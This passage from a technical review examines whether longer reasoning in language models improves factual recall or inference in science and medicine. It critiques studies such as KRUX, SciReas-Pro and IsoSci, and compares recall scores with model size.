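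This doesn't violate the bound. The weights contain information about heptane through its neighbours, and the model needs a few steps of reasoning to get at it. The assumption that answers to different questions are independent is wrong here, so a model can know something about a fact missing from its training text. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this by writing the answer to a science question as $A=f(c,K)$, where $K$ is background knowledge and $f$ is the reasoning that applies it. Thinking can help a model retrieve $K$ and carry out $f$, but it can't replace a missing part of $K$.

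The limit is also weaker when some answers are much more likely than others. If nearly all known members of a protein family bind zinc, a model can guess that a new member does too and usually be right. The limit then depends on how uncertain the answer is given the question, and that uncertainty may be far lower than the number of possible answers suggests.

How much longer thinking can help with recall varies a lot within science. Boiling points in a series of similar molecules follow a smooth trend. Melting points are less regular because they depend on how molecules pack into a crystal, and a gene's name or a strain's catalogue number may be as arbitrary as a birthday. SimpleQA is full of names and dates, so its results probably understate what longer thinking can do for more regular facts. None of the three tests separates regular facts from arbitrary ones, so the size of the difference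 is unknown. Even for heptane's boiling point, longer thinking would stop helping once the model had interpolated the value from similar molecules.

### Thinking budgets on medical questions

Medical exams require both stored facts and inference. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning*, tested Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models at different thinking budgets on 15 sets of 200 questions. Most models improved quickly up to 256 tokens and only slowly beyond 512. DeepSeek-R1's smaller budgets came from cutting a full trace short, so some of its early gain may reflect scores that were low because its reasoning was interrupted.

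Bi and colleagues also fit a formula in which accuracy grows with the logarithm of the budget. The formula implies a gain of about 44 points in the first 255 tokens, but they report improvements from thinking of 15–20% for small models and 5–10% for large ones, so the measured results are a better guide.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *m1*, found a later plateau. They trained Qwen2.5 models on medical reasoning traces, and accuracy rose until about 4,000 thinking tokens. Most of the training traces were around 1,000 tokens long and few went beyond 3,000, so the models may not have learned to use longer reasoning. Adding "Wait" to make them reconsider barely helped.

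The individual failures that Huang and colleagues describe are consistent with an information limit. One question required knowing that the anterior ethmoidal artery belongs to the internal carotid system. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 examples lacked this fact, reasoned the longest and got the question wrong. A model of the same size trained on 23,000 examples and a larger model both had the fact and needed only a short trace. On another question, about a fused kidney, a model first chose the right artery and then, when made to think again, recalled something false and changed its answer. Huang and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common either failure is.

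The clearest evidence against an early plateau comes from *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* (Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula, 2026), in which models were repeatedly asked to reflect until their reasoning reached a minimum length. On 7,663 closed-book medical questions, the accuracy of MedGemma 27B, a medically trained model from Google, rose from 58.1% at 128 tokens to 80.1% at 1,024. The gains were already slowing, with 10 points between 256 and 512 tokens and 5 points over the next 512. The experiment stopped at 1,024 tokens, so it didn't test much longer thinking. The Gemini models were also still improving on SimpleQA up to that budget.

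Gemma-3 27B, the same model without the medical training, gained only 4.7 points over the same range, and MedGemma 4B gained 2.6. One explanation is that longer thinking helps more when a model has more medical knowledge to draw on. Medical training may also have taught the larger model how to reason through exam questions, and it isn't possible to tell these two effects apart from the scores.

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula then gave the models the research abstract that contained the answer. All five did much better, but their accuracy peaked early and had fallen by 7 to 13 points at 1,024 tokens. In the search experiment, by contrast, access to information made extra compute more useful. The results probably differ because a model with a search tool still has to find and connect documents, whereas a model with the right abstract has little to do except read it, and further thinking gives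 it chances to abandon a correct answer.

In *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies for Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast between easy and hard tasks. Larger budgets gave most reasoning-trained models little or no improvement on PubMedQA, where the prompt includes the abstract. They helped on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level exam questions with ten options, and on calculations from patient notes. When the researchers repeatedly forced one of the m1 models to revise its PubMedQA answers, the right answer appeared more often among its attempts, but its final answer was right less often.

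*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) gives an example of this on a simple recall question. Asked which of several nerves is longest, a model correctly wrote that the vagus reaches the abdomen. It then suggested that the branches of the trigeminal nerve might have a greater total length, and answered trigeminal.

A peak in accuracy at a moderate thinking budget doesn't prove that the model lacks the facts it needs. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same rise and fall in reasoning research generally. In one experiment from *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as forced thinking grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. Establishing missing knowledge as the cause would require showing that the model answers correctly when given the missing fact.

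*Medmarks* (2026) reports that models typically write more on medical questions they get wrong, and *Medical reasoning in LLMs* reports the same for DeepSeek-R1. This correlation is even weaker evidence, because harder questions lead to both longer traces and more wrong answers, as chemistry questions do on GPQA Diamond.

Some developers may want to save tokens by turning off thinking for recall questions. In *To Reason or Not to* (2026), two small models first predicted whether a medical question needed reasoning and wrote out their working only if they predicted it did. This cut token use by 8–47% and lowered accuracy by at most 4%. But neither model had the kind of reasoning training that GPT-5 has. Skipping the first 480 tokens of thinking would have halved GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA, so a short thinking budget is a safer way to save tokens than no thinking at all.

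## Experiments that tell missing facts from failed reasoning

Reasoning training can raise science scores by improving recall as well as inference. Researchers have tried to separate the two by labelling questions, giving models the facts, and writing pairs of questions that need the same steps but different facts. Giving models the facts has been the most informative method, though the facts may also hint at the answer. The main claim from the paired questions is that 91.3% of reasoning gains depend on knowledge, but chance alone would produce a similar figure.

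### Labelling questions with a classifier

Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Knowledge*, trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, to sort biomedical questions into recall-heavy and reasoning-heavy ones. They trained it on about 2,270 examples from MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions that experts had already labelled as testing mainly knowledge or mainly reasoning.

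On 100 questions it hadn't seen, the classifier matched the original label 81% of the time, compared with 79% for medically trained annotators. The classifier is therefore about as reliable as a person, but people often disagree on this task. When Thapa and colleagues ran it on 11 medical and science tests, it labelled only 32.8% of the questions as reasoning-heavy.

These labels don't cleanly separate facts from inference. One question labelled reasoning-heavy asks for the best treatment for a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a neighbour's tractor and is sweating and wheezing, with constricted pupils. The solver has to infer pesticide poisoning, but also has to know its signs and the antidote. Another question, labelled recall-heavy, asks why genetic drift matters less in human evolution now than 20,000 years ago. Someone who knows what drift is could work out the answer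 from population growth.

Question length explains much of the labelling. A simple model given only the number of words in a question matches the original labels 72% of the time, because the reasoning questions tend to describe a patient in detail. The classifier may therefore mislabel a short physics problem as recall. An earlier version of the paper, *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025), reports that the classifier labelled only 15 of 390 GPQA questions as reasoning-heavy. Those 390 questions are probably mainly physics and chemistry, the subjects in which o1 gained most, because they make up most of GPQA, which has relatively few biology questions. The classifier is more reliable on medical exam questions like those it was trained on.

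The table shows how four changes affected accuracy on each group. The last three rows show successive changes to one model, Llama-3.1-8B. The m23k data set contains about 23,000 medical questions with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1.

| Change | Recall-heavy | Reasoning-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 73.0% → 77.0% | 58.5% → 68.9% |
| Llama, direct answers → step-by-step prompt | 48.4% → 56.9% | 36.0% → 40.7% |
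| Llama, step-by-step prompt → training on m23k | 56.9% → 60.5% | 40.7% → 47.1% |
| Llama, m23k → added reinforcement learning | 60.5% → 63.6% | 47.1% → 49.0% |

The reasoning-trained o4-mini beat GPT-4o by 10.4 points on reasoning-heavy questions and by 4.0 on recall-heavy ones. The gap was also larger on reasoning-heavy questions when measured in log-odds or as the share of errors removed. But these are different models, so reasoning training may not account for the whole gap.

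Asking Llama to work step by step helped by 8.5 points on recall-heavy questions and 4.7 points on reasoning-heavy ones, but training it on m23k then helped more on reasoning-heavy questions. The prompting result makes sense if writing a short trace helps a model retrieve facts, and if few clinical questions require the kind of calculation that Sprague and colleagues found to benefit most from working step by step.

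For the reinforcement learning in the last row, Thapa and colleagues used 7,627 hard questions that the classifier had labelled reasoning-heavy. Recall scores still rose more than reasoning scores, by 3.1 points compared with 1.9. With the same number of hard recall-heavy questions, the gains were 2.2 and 1.6 points. The differences between the two question sets are too small to show which was better, since the margins of error are about 1 point for recall and 1.5 for reasoning, but they suggest that the type of training question mattered little.

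Wrong labels make the two groups look more alike than they are. Thapa and colleagues had experts check 100 questions from outside MedXpertQA, half from each predicted group, and the experts agreed with the classifier on 85%. If 15% of each group belongs in the other, and those questions are typical of the group they belong in, the measured difference between the groups is 70% of the true one. o4-mini's additional gain of 6.4 points on reasoning-heavy questions would then be about 9. The same correction would also widen the opposite gap that Llama showed with a step-by-step prompt, so wrong labels can't explain why the two results disagree.

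Thapa and colleagues also tested reasoning without changing the facts stored in the models. They started each model's answer with a sentence that suggested a wrong option and expressed doubt about it, then let the model continue. The Llama model trained on m23k fell from 60.5% to 49.9% on recall-heavy questions and from 47.1% to 35.8% on reasoning-heavy ones, while o4-mini's scores hardly changed on either. The facts were still in Llama's weights, so the new errors occurred because it failed to recover from the wrong suggestion.

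In percentage points, the false start lowered the m23k model's scores almost equally on the two groups of questions, by 10.6 and 11.3. Thapa and colleagues divide each loss by the original score, which is why they conclude that the false start does more damage on reasoning-heavy questions. When they added similar false starts to about a quarter of the training examples, the losses fell to 2.8 points on both groups, so a model can apparently learn to recover from a false start without learning more medicine.

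### Questions that a model solves only at high effort

A classifier gives each question one label for all models, although one model may have to work out an answer that another remembers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, instead used models' results to choose the questions. They assembled SciReas, a set of 15,567 questions from ten existing tests in science, mathematics and engineering, and ran o3-mini and o4-mini on it at low and high effort settings. The 1,260 questions that either model got wrong at low effort and right at high effort make up SciReas-Pro.

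GPT-5 scored 3.01 points higher on SciReas at high reasoning effort than at low effort, and 12.22 points higher on SciReas-Pro. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gaps were 0.35 and 2.30 points. Li and colleagues attribute these gaps to extra reasoning rather than missing facts, because each model's weights are the same at both settings.

This is partly circular, since Li and colleagues chose questions on which more effort had helped and then found that more effort helped. The result would be meaningless for o3-mini and o4-mini, which were used to choose the questions. GPT-5 and Gemini were not used to choose them, so their wider gaps show that different models tend to benefit from extra effort on some of the same questions, but not whether the models reasoned better or recalled more.

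More effort hardly changed o4-mini's accuracy on closed-book factual questions, so better recall probably explains relatively few of the questions it solved only at high effort. For a second version of the set, Li and colleagues selected 3,208 questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly only with thinking on. This version probably includes more recall, because turning thinking on does help models recall stored facts. Effort gaps were still wider on this set than on SciReas, growing from 1.8 to 7.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 2.2 to 4.4 for o3. This suggests that the wider gaps don't depend on using an OpenAI model to select the questions.

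Li and colleagues also read a sample of 80 cases in which the models failed at low effort, and attributed 90% of the failures to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge. When they used GPT-4.1 as a judge, the figure was 91%. However, their instructions to GPT-4.1 said that the questions were reasoning-intensive and that the wrong answer came from a "low-reasoning model", which encourages that verdict.

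They also report that models largely agree on which questions need high effort (79–81% on GPQA). This figure appears to include all the questions, most of which don't need high effort. If two models each improved on a random tenth of the questions, they would agree on 82% of all the questions by chance. The wider gaps for GPT-5 and Claude are therefore better evidence that models benefit from high effort on the same questions.

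The selection strongly favoured calculation. Based on a simple check for numbers in the question, 93% of SciReas-Pro questions are mathematical, compared with 64% in SciReas. Excluding open-ended tasks graded by a language model, SciReas-Pro contains 11% of the mathematics questions in SciReas, 8% of the physics questions and 7% of the chemistry questions. In biology, it contains 15% of SeqQA, a set of 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences, but under 4% of the other biology questions.

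Biology again seems to benefit little from extra reasoning, except on tasks that involve working through a sequence. This may be partly because o3-mini already scored over 80% at low effort on the tests that supplied most of the other biology questions. The published SciReas-Pro set also doesn't quite match its description. o3-mini's score on the 692 problems of SciBench, a college-level test, rose by 20.3 points, so at least about 140 answers must have changed from wrong to right, but SciReas-Pro contains only 40 SciBench problems. The shares by subject may partly reflect some further selection.

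A question left out of SciReas-Pro doesn't necessarily test recall, either. Li and colleagues give the example of a question asking which of four molecules has a certain symmetry, and they describe solving it as mostly recall. But the solver has to use spatial reasoning to work out how each molecule looks when rotated or reflected. If a model is poor at this, more effort may not help, and the question would be left out for that reason.

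### Supplying the facts

A more direct test is to give a model the facts and see whether it still fails. In KRUX, Li and colleagues' version of this test, DeepSeek-R1 first works through a question, then turns its reasoning trace into a list of general statements, leaving out anything that refers to the specific question. A weaker model then receives the list followed by the question.

When given R1's facts, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 35.27% to 47.19% on GPQA. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of the same model on R1's reasoning traces, and these scored only 39.5–41.6% without the facts. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 28.13% to 43.57% with the facts, while its fine-tuned versions scored 36.2–39.4% without them. For these small models, having the right facts available raised scores more than training on a stronger model's reasoning traces did.

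Li and colleagues point out that the models may have stored some of these facts but failed to retrieve them. Either way, the experiment can test whether fine-tuning still helps once a model has the facts. The table compares the original models with versions fine-tuned only on mathematics traces. Each prompt contains a list of facts taken from either the model's own trace or R1's.

| Model | GPQA, own facts | GPQA, R1's facts | MMLU-Pro subset, own facts | MMLU-Pro subset, R1's facts |
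|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 47.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths traces | 39.5% | 53.5% | 66.9% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1% | 43.6% | 47.7% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths traces | 36.2% | 53.8% | 59.7% | 69.0% |

Supplying the facts on R1's list did not eliminate the fine-tuned models' lead, as it should have if fine-tuning only helped them retrieve those facts. On GPQA the lead grew, from 5.2 to 6.3 points for Qwen and from 7.1 to 10.2 for Llama. On the MMLU-Pro subset it shrank by about a third, from 7.9 to 5.1 points for Qwen and from 11.9 to 8.5 for Llama. Much of the benefit of fine-tuning therefore seems to come from using facts better, and some of it, at least on MMLU-Pro, from retrieving them.

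On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology, R1's facts raised Qwen's score from 30.9% to 41.4%, but fine-tuning on mathematics made almost no difference with or without them. The same fine-tuning raised Llama's score by 0.4 points with its own facts and by 3.3 points with R1's. The right facts thus improved scores on the laboratory questions much more than training in mathematical reasoning did, though changing the order of the facts shifted the results by several points.

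### Whether the facts give away the solution

R1 lists only the few facts it found relevant, out of the thousands it could have mentioned. Choosing relevant facts is part of solving a hard problem, so even a list of entirely general facts would spare the weaker model some of the reasoning. A list can also include conclusions that R1 reached while answering the question.

Li and colleagues give an example that comes close to doing so. A GPQA question describes a therapy in which a short synthetic molecule makes a cell skip a faulty section of a gene, and asks which of four structures isn't involved. The answer is R-loops, which form when RNA pairs with DNA. R1's list includes the statement that R-loops "are not directly involved in spliceosome-mediated splicing", the process that the therapy alters. It includes a similar statement about the polyA tail, which leaves the model with at most two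 plausible answers. The list from Qwen's own trace includes a more direct statement, that this use of the molecule doesn't involve R-loops.

The researchers nevertheless report finding no part of an answer in any of the lists they checked from 300 traces. Their standard must have been lenient, or this example is unusual.

Their main argument against leakage is that a model doesn't improve when given the list of facts from its own reasoning trace. Qwen scored 34.2% with its own facts and 35.3% without any. But any answer leaked by such a list would be the one the model was already going to give, which is usually wrong for Qwen on GPQA. R1 answers correctly far more often, so hints in its lists would usually point to the right answer, and this control can't detect that.

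In another test, Li and colleagues mixed R1's facts for each MMLU-Pro question with facts from five other questions in the same subject. Qwen's gain fell from 9.8 to 5.9 points and Llama's from 12.8 to 10.4. The original facts were still in the prompt along with any hints, so the test mainly shows that the models could find useful statements among irrelevant ones. Most of the gains also remained when other models extracted the facts, but those models worked from the same R1 traces.

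A stricter test would remove every statement that mentions an answer option or rejects a possible explanation. When Gekhman and colleagues did something similar in their work on priming, a smaller benefit remained. A smaller benefit may well remain here too, so 12 points is best read as an upper limit on how much the facts alone raise Qwen's GPQA score.

### Training on mathematics alone

The fine-tuning on mathematics used about 462,000 R1 traces on competition problems and no science questions, yet it raised GPQA scores from 35.3% to 39.5% for Qwen and from 28.1% to 36.2% for Llama. The models may have become better at the mathematics that science questions require, or better at recalling scientific facts they had already stored.

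To test the second explanation, Li and colleagues took the facts that the maths-trained models used on science questions and turned them into a multiple-choice quiz. The original models did about as well on the quiz as the maths-trained ones, so the training had added few of these facts, if any. On the GPQA facts, Qwen scored 72.3% before the training and 73.0% after it, while Llama scored 70.9% before and 68.9% after.

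When the experimenters gave the original Qwen the maths-trained model's list of facts instead of its own, its score on the MMLU-Pro subset rose from 59.0% to 63.7%, which closed over half of the gap between the two models. Li and colleagues conclude that the training made the model better at recalling relevant knowledge. This is plausible, because Zhang and colleagues' controlled training of Qwen3-8B also improved its retrieval of facts it hadn't trained on. But a model that answers more questions correctly also writes lists with better hints about the answers, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

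The results on SciReas-Pro suggest that mathematical skill was the more important benefit, at least on hard questions. Li and colleagues split the questions by whether they contain a number (other than in a name or formula such as H₂O) and tested models trained on mathematics, on science and engineering, or on both.

| Training traces | Qwen, with numbers | Qwen, without | Llama, with numbers | Llama, without |
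|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 12.5% | 11.5% | 13.6% |
| Mathematics | 17.6% | 13.6% | 17.2% | 13.6% |
| Science and engineering | 15.5% | 23.9% | 14.2% | 15.9% |
| Both | 20.6% | 28.4% | 16.0% | 23.9% |

Training on mathematics helped both models on questions with numbers. On the 88 questions without numbers, it added one correct answer for Qwen and none for Llama. If it had greatly improved recall of scientific facts, scores on these questions should have risen too. Training on science traces added ten correct answers on the same 88 questions for Qwen but only two for Llama, and with so few questions that difference could be due to chance.

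Leading models show a similar split without additional training. Li and colleagues found that raising the effort setting on SciReas helped more on questions with numbers than on questions without them. Sprague and colleagues had found a similar pattern for questions with an equals sign.

### Pairs of questions with the same steps

In *ISOSCI*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tried to change the facts a question requires while keeping the reasoning the same. Their benchmark, IsoSci, has 144 pairs of questions from different sciences. In one pair, the physics question gives the amount, temperature and volume of a gas and asks for its pressure. The chemistry question gives the concentration and dissociation constant of a weak acid and asks for the pH. Both require the solver to recall a formula, insert the numbers and calculate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the partner questions, and three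 language models checked that each pair matched.

The experimenters then made five comparisons, each between a reasoning model and a conventional one or between the same model with reasoning on and off. They counted a gain whenever the reasoning version correctly answered a question that the other version got wrong. In their view, a gain on both questions in a pair reflects better reasoning, while a gain on only one reflects knowledge, because better reasoning should have helped with the other question too. Of the 69 cases in which a pair showed a gain, 63 had it on only one question, hence the claim that 91.3% of reasoning gains depend on knowledge.

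The measure would give a high figure even if the gains had nothing to do with knowledge. Suppose a conventional model gets 40% of questions wrong, and better reasoning corrects a random half of those errors. Each question then has a 20% chance of a gain. Both questions gain in 4% of pairs and only one gains in 32%, so the measure would count 89% of the pairs with a gain as knowledge-dependent, even though every gain came from reasoning. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is an upper bound, because improved reasoning may help on just one question of a pair, but in this example the bound provides almost no information.

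Their counts make it possible to check how many shared gains chance would produce, a calculation the paper doesn't include. Let $g$ be the number of questions on which a comparison shows a gain, out of 288. If each question is equally likely to gain, and a gain on one has no bearing on its partner, the expected number of pairs in which both gain is

$$144\left(\frac{g}{288}\right)^2.$$

| Comparison | Questions with a gain | Shared gains expected | Shared gains observed |
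|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on and off | 21 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning on and off | 8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B | 22 | 0.8 | 4 |
| All five | 75 | 2.3 | 6 |

If gains on the two questions in a pair were independent, about 97% of the pairs with a gain would show it on only one question. The observed figure is 91.3%, and six pairs gained on both questions, more than twice the number expected. The data therefore weakly suggest that gains carry over between sciences, the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

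That evidence is also weak. If gains on the two questions in a pair were independent, 2.3 shared gains would be expected, and six or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Four of the six come from a single comparison. Independence is also unlikely to hold exactly. The experimenters matched the questions in each pair for difficulty, so both may be near the limit of what a model can do, and small changes could change both answers even if the questions share no reasoning.

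### Problems with the IsoSci gains

The total number of correct answers barely changed in the comparisons that best isolate reasoning. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B correctly answered 21 questions it had missed with reasoning off, but missed 20 it had previously answered correctly. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained eight correct answers and lost nine. Random variation between runs could produce this pattern, as could a setting that had no real effect on the model.

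With this prompt, the two modes are likely to differ only slightly. Abdaljalil and colleagues told the models to "think step by step" and show their reasoning in both modes, and the final answers were about equally long in the 20 cases the researchers inspected. The experiment therefore measured how much a separate reasoning trace adds to an answer that already includes reasoning. It may add very little on questions with three to five steps.

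The paper also excluded 23.1% of model calls across all its tests, mostly because responses reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. On IsoSci, Qwen3-32B gave no valid answer to 88 of the 288 questions with reasoning on and 86 with it off. The main counts appear to treat these as wrong answers, so some of the recorded gains may only mean that one response finished and the other didn't. When invalid answers were left out, the share of gains that were knowledge-dependent in the three main comparisons fell only from 95.3% to 94.4%. But this share would be expected to stay high, because it is high for almost any kind of gain.

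The scores for o3-mini also look wrong. Abdaljalil and colleagues report that it scored 60.0% on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, compared with 79.2% for the conventional GPT-4o-mini. Li and colleagues measured o3-mini at 82–85% on their subset of MMLU-Pro, a harder test. The most likely explanation is that the grading program parsed many of o3-mini's responses incorrectly. The same problem could explain much of its 24.7-point deficit on IsoSci, which the paper presents as evidence that the value of reasoning models depends on the benchmark.

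One of the paper's example pairs doesn't separate reasoning from knowledge. The "physics" question asks for the probability that the average oxygen intake of 47 people falls within a certain range, and the "chemistry" question asks the same about the average concentration of 36 salt solutions. Both give the mean and standard deviation, so answering them takes the same statistics and no physics or chemistry. A gain on only one of them is therefore very unlikely to come from knowledge of that science.

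The chemistry question also has a wrong answer key. Its range runs from 2 standard errors below the mean to about 1.29 above it, which gives a probability of about 0.878, but the listed answer is 0.6247, the correct answer to the physics question. A model that solves both problems correctly gets credit only for the physics question, so better reasoning on this pair would be counted as a knowledge-dependent gain. Two PhD-level annotators reviewed 50 candidate pairs and mostly agreed with the model judges, but they rated how well the questions matched, which doesn't guarantee the answer keys are right.

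The pairs could still be a useful test if the researchers corrected the keys, sampled many answers to each question and compared the shared gains with chance. They could also put the necessary formula in each prompt. If reasoning helps on these questions mainly by retrieving knowledge, supplying the formula should remove most of its benefit. Li and colleagues ran the closest existing test of that prediction by supplying lists of facts, and on GPQA the fine-tuned models kept their entire lead.

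## Stored facts, reasoning skill and model size

A model has to store each arbitrary fact separately, but it can use one method of calculation on thousands of problems. We should therefore expect large models to recall more facts, and small models to be able to learn to reason well. Developers' published scores mostly fit this. Small models score far below large ones on SimpleQA, but often only a few points below them on GPQA. They rarely outscore large models with the same training, though, and some of their weakness in science probably comes from missing facts.

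### How many facts fit in a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of facts, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), to measure how much knowledge a model can store. They found that it can store about 2 bits per parameter (an individual number in the model's weights), even when each parameter is compressed to 8 bits. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

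At 2 bits per parameter, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has 20.9 billion parameters, could store about 42 billion bits, or 5 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the largest open models, has 1.6 trillion parameters and could store 3.2 trillion bits, or 400 gigabytes.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even at 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Yet gpt-oss-20b, with three times as many parameters, answered only 6.7% of SimpleQA correctly, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The 2-bit figure is a ceiling, and ordinary training probably leaves models well below it. Parameters also have to hold grammar and skills, and a model may need to see a fact many times before it stores it. Bojie Li cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion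 parameters and 100 passes through the data.

The facts also have to be in the training text. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), models trained on ordinary text scored 12.5% on LAMA, a test of simple facts, at 135 million parameters, 20.8% at 360 million and 34.7% at 1.7 billion. Versions trained on anonymised text never scored above 3.9%, whatever their size.

### Recall and size across 201 models

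Bojie Li tested 201 models on factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Many of the questions ask when an institution was founded or what a particular computer scientist works on. He fitted a trend to the scores of 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Among these models, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores.

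That fit is tighter than it would be on an ordinary test because Li used model size to choose the questions. He ran six models of increasing size and dropped any question that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. He checks the trend by leaving out one model at a time, but this doesn't correct for the selection because the questions stay the same. SimpleQA is a fairer test because its questions weren't chosen this way. Size explained 90% of the variation there too, though across only 10 models.

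Li also estimated how scores changed over time for models of the same size. Recall scores barely rose, by 0.13 points a month on his own test, which could be chance, and by 0.03 on SimpleQA. GPQA Diamond scores rose by about 2 points a month, and size explained only 52% of their variation. Reasoning training is one likely cause of the GPQA gains, though better pre-training text and leaked test questions could also contribute.

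Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. For these models, total parameters predicted recall better than the number used per token, explaining 67% of the variation compared with 41%. The two gpt-oss models fit this pattern. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), gpt-oss-120b has 5.6 times as many parameters as gpt-oss-20b but uses only 1.4 times as many per token. It answered 16.8% of SimpleQA questions correctly, two and a half times the smaller model's share.

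Model size matters most for moderately obscure facts. A tenfold increase in size added about 7 points on Li's easiest questions, 30 points on the fourth difficulty level and 2 points on the hardest, where the median model got only about 8% right. How often people write down a fact seems to matter more than how famous its subject is. For the most prominent places and institutions, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. A small model may therefore recall most textbook chemistry, which many documents repeat, but not a property that only a few papers report.

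Recall scores depend on more than model size. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a knowledge benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, places Llama 3.1 405B among the models with lower knowledge, despite its 405 billion parameters. The model also ranks among those that rarely give wrong answers, so some of its low accuracy may come from declining to answer. Li found a clear case of declined questions lowering a score. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% on his test and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, but on the fifth level Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet only 15%.

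Even the best models miss many facts. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience in November 2025, both at 39%. On Li's test, which was also run on models from 2026, GPT-5.5 reached 82.6% overall, but the leading models got only about 22–28% on the hardest level.

### Paired scores on GPQA and SimpleQA

Most of the scores below come from OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public table of the company's own test results. Its "GPQA" column almost certainly refers to GPQA Diamond, because o1-preview's score of 73.3% matches OpenAI's earlier Diamond result. The DeepSeek scores come from *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) and use SimpleQA Verified. Each cell gives the larger model's score first.

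| Larger and smaller model | GPQA | SimpleQA | Does the ranking reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 and o3-mini (high effort) | 69.5%, 77.2% | 62.5%, 13.8% | Yes |
| o1 and o4-mini (high effort) | 75.7%, 81.3% | 42.6%, 19.3% | Yes |
| o3 and o4-mini (both high effort) | 83.4%, 81.3% | 48.6%, 19.3% | No |
| o1 and o1-mini | 75.7%, 60.0% | 42.6%, 7.6% | No |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 66.3%, 65.0% | 41.6%, 16.8% | No |
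| GPT-4o (August 2024) and GPT-4o mini | 53.1%, 40.2% | 40.1%, 9.5% | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4-Flash (both highest effort) | 90.1%, 88.1% | 57.9%, 34.1% | No |

OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its models in this table. In *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), the company called GPT-4.5 its largest chat model so far, and in *Introducing SimpleQA* it suggested that its mini models answer fewer questions correctly because smaller models know less.

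The ranking reverses only when the smaller model has had reasoning training that the larger one lacks, or a newer version of that training. GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training, and o4-mini came out after o1. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 announcement gives slightly different scores but the same reversal. The gap was wider in mathematics, where o3-mini scored 87.3% on the 2024 AIME and GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%.

In the other five pairs, the larger model leads on both tests, but by much more on SimpleQA. In log-odds, the SimpleQA gap is at least three times the GPQA gap in all five pairs, so the difference isn't just an effect of the scale used to measure scores.

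GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini are only 1.3 points apart on GPQA, and neither is a reasoning-trained model, so reasoning training can't be the whole explanation. Something else, perhaps better training text, must have helped the smaller model score nearly as high.

The two gpt-oss models show the same contrast between recall and reasoning. *LLMs4All* describes gpt-oss-120b as nearly equal to o4-mini on the main reasoning benchmarks. In its model card, OpenAI reports SimpleQA scores of 16.8% for gpt-oss-120b and 23.4% for o4-mini, and attributes the difference to gpt-oss-120b's smaller size.

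Comparing GPT-4.1 with o3 may show what reasoning training adds at a fixed model size, if Epoch AI is right that OpenAI could have built o3 on GPT-4.1. At its default effort setting, o3 scored 16.5 points higher on GPQA (82.8% versus 66.3%) and 7.8 points higher on SimpleQA (49.4% versus 41.6%). On Li's questions, the two models nearly tied, at 76.9% and 77.2%. Reasoning training may have helped o3 retrieve some facts, but these scores give little reason to think the training stored many more in the model.

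### Can more thinking make up for a smaller size?

DeepSeek's two models are easier to compare because the developer has published their sizes and training methods. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. DeepSeek-AI pre-trained them on almost equal amounts of text (32 and 33 trillion tokens), gave both the same later training and tested each at three effort settings.

| Effort | GPQA Diamond, Flash | GPQA Diamond, Pro | SimpleQA Verified, Flash | SimpleQA Verified, Pro |
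|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 71.2% | 72.9% | 23.1% | 45.0% |
| Middle | 87.4% | 89.1% | 28.9% | 46.2% |
| Highest | 88.1% | 90.1% | 34.1% | 57.9% |

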